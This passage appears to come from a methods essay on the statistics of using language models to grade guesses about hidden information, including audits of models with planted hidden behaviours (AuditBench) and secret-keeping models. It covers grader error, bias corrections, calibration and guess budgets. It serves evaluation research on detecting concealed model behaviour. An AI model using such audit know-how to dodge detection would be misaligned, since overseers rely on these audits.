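Letting several graders vote to offset one grader's mistakes works well with people, because their errors are often independent. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96.

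Model graders share much of their training data and can agree for the same wrong reason. Ba and colleagues had a panel of 17 models choose between two candidate answers. The majority chose the wrong one on 23% of items from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on 34% of comparisons between chatbot responses. A reference answer would probably lower these rates, but it wouldn't make the graders' errors independent. If the answer key omits a correct answer, every grader may reject that answer.

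Agreement among graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three models to grade analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases on a five-point scale. The models agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators agreed among themselves, but they didn't match the humans' scores well enough to replace the annotators. The models still differed on conciseness, where DeepSeek V4 Pro's average scores ranged from 4.4 to 4.9 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 3.2 to 4.0.

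All three models did rank the three experimental settings in the same order as the humans. That makes them more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how well each one works. The same is probably true of model graders in many evaluations of hidden information, as long as their errors don't fall mainly on one method.

A panel can still help evaluators decide what to check by hand. Ba and colleagues combined several warning signs, including uncertainty among the graders and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. In the half of the MMLU items with the fewest warning signs, the panel's error rate was 6% instead of 23%, so human reviewers could concentrate on the other half.

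### The case for model graders

The alternatives to a model grader also have serious faults. Under exact matching, correct EVOUNA answers lost 82% of their credit, mainly because the systems worded them differently from the reference answers. More lenient text matching accepted many of these answers, but it still took more credit from correct answers than the yes-or-no model grader did, and gave more credit to wrong ones.

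Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of grading free text, but they also show the guesser the possible answers, which raises the chance baseline. An auditor of an unfamiliar model has no such list, so a multiple-choice score would be weak evidence of whether the auditor could discover the behaviour unaided.

Human graders are slow, and they also disagree with each other. Annotators in the EVOUNA study reached a kappa of 0.74 before a third settled their disputes, even though they could look up the answers. The model graders cost about $8 per 10,000 answers. It makes sense for the model to grade every answer and for people to check enough of its grades to measure its errors.

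### Testing a grader on guesses at hidden information

The error rates above come from trivia, medical and legal questions and from chatbot responses, not from guesses at hidden information. The closest evidence on such guesses comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who marked 22 audit reports by hand while tuning their rubric, and from Staab and colleagues, who reviewed the guesses that GPT-4 rejected.

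Evaluators who plant the information can easily test a grader's specificity, because they can produce as many wrong pairings as they like. They can pair a list of predictions about one target with another target's behaviour, as in the control suggested for AuditBench's evidence test. Nearly every "yes" should then be a mistake. A person needs to read the accepted cases, because some lists may happen to include the other target's behaviour, such as flattery. If the grader accepted none of 100 wrong guesses, the evaluators could be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 3% of similar wrong guesses.

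Graders can easily reject mismatched pairs, but a real investigator's wrong guesses are often close to the truth. The test should therefore include near misses, such as the right behaviour with the wrong trigger or a preference for the wrong country. People can write these for each planted behaviour, along with several correct paraphrases to measure sensitivity. For 14 behaviours, five near misses and five paraphrases each would make 140 test cases, which the evaluators could reuse whenever they changed the grader or its prompt.

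## How guess budget and grader error combine, and how to correct for them

A grader that accepts 2% of wrong guesses is slightly better than the graders in the fire-safety and trivia studies, which accepted about 3%. But if a guesser may submit ten guesses, the same grader can credit almost one in five lists that contain no correct guess. Evaluators can correct for this if they know how often the grader errs on lists of that length.

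### How false credit grows with the list

Suppose the grader judges each guess separately, accepts each wrong guess with probability *f*, and makes its errors independently. It rejects one wrong guess with probability 1 − f and all *k* wrong guesses with probability (1 − f)^k. A list of *k* wrong guesses therefore gets credit with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Wrong guesses accepted (*f*) | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 5 guesses | 10 guesses | 50 guesses |
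|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 63.6% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

When these probabilities are small, they are close to *k* times *f*. To keep false credit at 2% with ten guesses, an evaluator would need a grader that accepts only about 0.2% of wrong guesses. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the evaluator would need to see the grader reject about 1,500 wrong guesses in a row.

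### A gain of 10 points that looks like 21

Take a guesser that finds the hidden information in 20% of trials with one guess and 30% with ten. The grader accepts 90% of correct guesses and 2% of wrong ones. With one guess, the reported score is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 19.6%,

which is almost exactly right, because the correct guesses that the grader rejects nearly cancel out the wrong ones it accepts.

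With ten guesses, suppose that each successful list contains one correct guess and nine wrong ones. The list misses out on credit only if the grader rejects all ten, which has probability 0.10 × 0.98^9, or 8.3%. It therefore gets credit 91.7% of the time, while a list with nothing correct gets credit 18.3% of the time. The reported score is

0.30 × 0.917 + 0.70 × 0.183 = 40.3%.

The true gain from the nine extra guesses is 10 points, but the reported gain is about 21. The share of credited successes that are false rises from 8% with one guess to 32% with ten.

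Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the point at which the two kinds of error cancel out. The raw score is too high if the true success rate is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity),

and too low if it is above. In this example, the threshold is 17% for single guesses and 69% for lists of ten. The same grader is therefore slightly too strict in one evaluation and much too lenient in the other.

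### When the errors are related

A grader's errors on one list are unlikely to be fully independent. The grader may accept many different wrong guesses if the planted behaviour is vague, such as "shows political bias", but will accept hardly any if it is specific, such as "never says the word gold".

One way to model this is to let *f* vary between targets while its average stays at 2%. In the table, *f* is assumed to follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities that vary.

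| Correlation between errors on the same target | False credit with ten wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 18.3% |
| 0.1 | 13.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% |
| 1 (all accepted or all rejected) | 2.0% |

Related errors reduce total false credit but concentrate it on a few targets. Suppose the grader accepts 20% of wrong guesses on one target in ten and none on the others. Overall, 8.9% of wrong lists get credit, but on the affected targets 89% do. Repeating the investigation wouldn't expose the problem. If an evaluator ran it 16 times on an affected target, most runs would get credit, and the false result would look reliable.

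Asking more graders may not help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fool at least six of eight model graders. Iyengar shows that a majority vote makes accepted answers less trustworthy if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Suppose 3% of wrong guesses each fool a grader 60% of the time, and the rest never do. One grader accepts 1.8% of wrong guesses, while a large panel accepts nearly 3%, an increase of about two-thirds. If one grader accepts each correct guess 90% of the time, the panel can raise that rate by at most a ninth, to 100%. With real graders, Iyengar found that the acceptance rate of wrong answers rose by the larger factor on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

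The formula doesn't apply if the grader gives one verdict for the whole list, as in AuditBench. A single verdict leaves fewer chances for error, but the grader may combine partial matches, so evaluators would have to measure the error rate directly.

The error rate can also depend on who is guessing. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compared the ordinary HumanEval tests with a much more thorough set. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises with the model's ability, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. If the same is true of guesses at hidden information, evaluators who switch to a stronger investigator need to measure the grader's errors again.

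Successes on hard targets are especially suspect. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that as accepted answers become rarer, a larger share of them are wrong. Suppose a grader accepts every correct guess and 2% of wrong ones. About 18% of accepted guesses are wrong if it accepts one guess in ten, and about 80% are wrong if it accepts one in forty.

### Correcting the reported score

Let θ be the true success rate and *p* the reported one. The reported successes are the correct answers that the grader accepts plus the wrong answers that it accepts:

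p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders. The correction requires a grader that does better than chance, so that the denominator is positive.

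In the example with ten guesses, the evaluation scores whole lists, and a list is correct if it contains at least one correct guess. The correction therefore needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity on lists of ten, which are 91.7% and 81.7%. The formula then gives (0.403 − 0.183)/0.734, which is the true 30%. Using the single-guess rates of 90% and 98% instead gives (0.403 − 0.02)/0.88, or 43.5%, which is further from the truth than the raw 40.3%.

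Lee and colleagues consider only single responses, so applying their formula to lists is an inference. The algebra is the same, but both rates must come from whole lists with the same guess budget. Calculating them from single guesses works only if the errors are independent.

The correction also affects comparisons between tools that have the same guess budget. If the grader's error rates are the same for both tools, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so the raw scores understate it. In AuditBench, the best tool led chat alone by 22.5 points. With a hypothetical grader sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 90% on whole lists, the corrected scores would be 56.5% and 30.0%, a difference of 26.5 points. A grader can therefore understate the benefit of a better tool even when it exaggerates the benefit of extra guesses.

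### Calibration and confidence intervals

To estimate the two rates, evaluators need a calibration sample, a set of lists marked by both people and the grader. Suppose people find *m₁* of these lists correct and *m₀* wrong. The estimated rates are uncertain, and the corrected score inherits their uncertainty. For *n* lists marked only by the grader, its variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)²,

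where *se* is sensitivity and *sp* is specificity. The square root of this, multiplied by 1.96, gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable for small samples.

Suppose the evaluators in the example have 900 lists of ten guesses and a calibration sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong lists. The corrected score is 30%, with a margin of about 9 points. Without the correction, they would report 40.3% with a margin of about 3 points, a narrower interval that doesn't contain the true value. With one guess per list, the margin of the corrected score would be about 4 points.

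Most of the uncertainty in the ten-guess result comes from the specificity estimate. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the calibration sample would use about 137 wrong lists and 63 correct ones here, which would reduce the margin from 8.7 to 8.1 points. The best split depends on the grader's error rates, so they suggest starting with about ten of each kind of list to estimate those rates.

The formula also assumes the lists are independent, so it understates the uncertainty for a benchmark like AuditBench, whose many runs cover only 14 behaviours.

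### How well the correction works

Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases. The usual confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few success rates where the errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time.

They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a tenth of the data used for calibration, the correction reduced the bias for all six models. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is often too wide to separate similar models.

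A small calibration sample can make a ranking worse. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked the six models correctly in 86% of random splits of the data, but the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With 40% of the data used for calibration, the corrected scores did better than the raw ones, at 75% against 61%. Evaluators who only want to know which tool is best may therefore do better with raw scores, if they have reason to think the grader judges all the tools alike.

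The correction still works when the calibration sample and the test have different shares of correct answers, a case in which several competing methods fail. But the grader must make errors at the same rates in both, so the calibration lists should be about as hard to grade as the test lists.

It may also be better to skip the model grader. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when it is more useful for people to check a grader than to mark a random sample themselves. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% to meet this condition. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot responses.

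The guess budget can change this tradeoff. Suppose people have time to mark 200 randomly chosen lists from the earlier example, and the model grader can mark as many more as the evaluators want.

| Margin of error | People mark 200 lists and report the result | People use the 200 lists to calibrate the grader |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | ±5.5 points | ±2.9 points |
| Ten guesses | ±6.4 points | ±6.7 points |

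The model grader halves the uncertainty when one guess is allowed, but with ten guesses it accepts so many wrong lists that the evaluators would do slightly better without it.

### Estimating the score and the errors together

The calibration lists also contain direct evidence about the success rate, but the correction formula doesn't use it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper studies how often a model fails, but the same mathematics applies to how often a guesser succeeds.

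Their method starts from the probability of each possible observation. For a list that people have marked, there are four:

| People | Grader | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | θ × se |
| Correct | Rejects | θ × (1 − se) |
| Wrong | Accepts | (1 − θ) × f |
| Wrong | Rejects | (1 − θ) × (1 − f) |

The rate at which the grader accepts wrong lists is *f*. For a list marked only by the grader, the probability of acceptance is θ × *se* + (1 − θ) × *f*. *Maximum likelihood* estimation finds the values of θ, *se* and *f* that make all the observed verdicts together most probable.

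With few human labels, the estimates of the grader's error rates can be implausible. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict each rate to its 75% credible interval, a range calculated from the human labels. For example, if people marked 35 lists as wrong and the grader accepted 7 of them, *f* must lie between about 14% and 29%. The range narrows with more labels. The restriction makes the estimate less noisy but can introduce a small bias.

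They tested this on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best comparable methods. If this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, that is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. A version that estimates the rates separately for different levels of grader confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. In tests on artificial data, the method also had a lower error than the Rogan and Gladen correction, especially with few labels.

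Evaluators of hidden behaviours might get a similar benefit by grouping lists by behaviour, since graders are probably more lenient when the behaviour is vague. But 100 human labels spread over 14 behaviours would give only about seven for each, too few to estimate the error rates precisely.

The method is least reliable when successes are rare, as they are for well-hidden secrets. In one test on artificial data, the true success rate was 1%, and the grader correctly graded 99% of successes and 99% of failures. With 25 human labels, the average estimate was 2.0%, no better than the grader's raw score. At that success rate, a sample of 25 labels will usually include no successes.

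Errors in the range for *f* also matter more than errors in the range for sensitivity when the success rate is low. At 20%, a one-point error in *f* causes about four times as much bias as a one-point error in sensitivity. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers fixed values for the error rates, not ranges calculated from the same labels that the method reuses.

### Two checks on the whole procedure

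These corrections deal with the grader, but an evaluation can also produce successes for other reasons, such as a common guess that happens to be right or a prompt that gives away the answer. Two checks, proposed here on the basis of the arithmetic above, would catch many of these problems. They are not established practice, although some studies of hidden information have run partial versions of them.

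The *empty-target check* extends the baseline suggested for AuditBench to other evaluations. Evaluators run the full procedure on a model with nothing hidden, so any credit the auditor receives must come from something other than hidden information. If the auditor is allowed to answer that it found nothing, the check also measures how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

In the *mismatched-answer check*, the evaluators grade the real lists from one target against another target's answer, as they would to test the grader's specificity. This requires only extra grading. For one set of AuditBench tools, comparing all 896 lists with each of the 13 other behaviours would produce 11,648 verdicts.

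| Problem | Empty target | Mismatched answer |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts unrelated guesses | Detects it | Detects it |
| Common guesses are often right by luck | Detects it | Detects it |
| The prompt or tools give away the answer | Detects it | Misses it |
| The auditor reports problems that don't exist | Detects it | Misses it |
| The grader accepts near misses | Mostly misses it | Mostly misses it |
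| The grader rejects correct guesses | Misses it | Misses it |

The two checks can disagree. A guesser might decode Cywiński and colleagues' encoded instruction directly from the prompt. Its guess would then match only that instruction, so it would take a run on a model without the secret-keeping training to reveal that the guess came from the prompt.

Personal attributes can't have an empty target, because every author has an age and a home town. But evaluators can grade guesses about one Reddit user against another user's attributes. This gives a realistic chance baseline because it reflects how common each attribute is and which answers the model favours.

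Suppose the grader accepts 250 of 1,000 mismatched lists, and people who read those 250 find that 100 do contain the other target's behaviour. The chance of a lucky match is then at least 10%. The grader wrongly accepted the other 150, which is about 17% of the 900 or so wrong lists.

Evaluators who have no estimate of sensitivity can also use mismatched answers to correct the score cautiously. If they assume that the grader never rejects a correct list, the formula gives the lowest success rate consistent with the reported score and the measured specificity. That rate is 27% in the earlier example, a little below the true 30%. It is a lower limit only if the mismatches are as hard to reject as the guesser's own mistakes, which is another reason to include near misses.

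### How many guesses to allow

A single guess is the right test when someone must act on one answer, such as a developer deciding what to retrain. The test then also measures how well the investigator chooses among its ideas.

Several guesses make sense when someone can check them. How many depends on the quality of the checks. Iyengar gives a formula for a person who picks at random among the candidates that pass. If each guess is correct with probability *q*, and the check passes correct guesses with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, then the person ends up with a correct answer with probability

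(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where *N* is the number of guesses, *a* is t × q, and *s* is a + f(1 − q). However many guesses the person checks, the probability can't rise above a/s. Suppose each guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the check passes 90% of correct guesses and 5% of wrong ones. With 50 guesses, the list contains a correct answer 99.5% of the time, but the person chooses one only 67% of the time.

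The gap can be large. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which released the data, drew 10,000 samples per problem and found that correct solutions were rare on many problems.

Stroebl and colleagues examined how a penalty for acting on a wrong answer affects the best number of attempts. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and simulated a programmer who uses the first one to pass the ordinary tests. A correct program earned one point, and a faulty one lost between zero and eight. When faulty programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For some weak models it was zero, so the programmer would have done better not to use the model.

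Allowing more guesses can lower the average score because the easy targets are solved early, leaving mainly the hard ones. Suppose half of all targets are easy, with a 50% chance of success per guess, and the other half are impossible. An auditor uses the same check as before and acts on the first guess that passes, gaining one point if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. The average score peaks at 0.32 points per target with a limit of four guesses. With a limit of 50, it is slightly below zero, because by then the auditor has acted on a false explanation for most of the impossible targets.

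A larger guess budget also fits cases where any leak is harmful. If a stalker can visit three towns, a list of three that includes the victim's town is dangerous even if that town is listed last. The budget should reflect how many guesses an attacker could realistically try. In these cases, rejecting a correct guess is a more worrying grading error than giving false credit, because it could lead a company to release a model that leaks, while false credit makes a model look less safe than it is. An evaluator who wants to claim that a secret is safe should therefore prioritize the grader's sensitivity.

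### Reporting success for every number of guesses

Single-guess scores discard useful evidence. An investigator whose second guess is correct clearly knows more than one whose ten guesses are all wrong, but both score zero. This is a good reason to collect several guesses, but it doesn't justify publishing only the score for the whole list.

Evaluators can instead ask for a ranked list of guesses, as Staab and colleagues did, and plot the success rate for each number of guesses next to the chance baseline. The grader must then judge the first guess, the first three and so on as separate lists, and the evaluators should correct each score with the grader's error rates for lists of that length.

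The table extends the earlier example with invented success rates for three and five guesses. It assumes that the hidden information is one of 100 equally likely options.

| Guesses | Guesser: true | Guesser: reported | Blind guesser: true | Blind guesser: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 19.6% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 25% | 27.0% | 3% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 27% | 31.5% | 5% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 30% | 40.3% | 10% | 25.6% |

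Allowing ten guesses instead of five raises the guesser's true score by only three points, although the reported score rises by almost nine. Replacing the last five guesses with random options not yet on the list would have gained 3.8 points, so those guesses show no knowledge of the target. Nearly all the evidence of skill is in the first few guesses, which a reader couldn't tell from the 40.3% alone.
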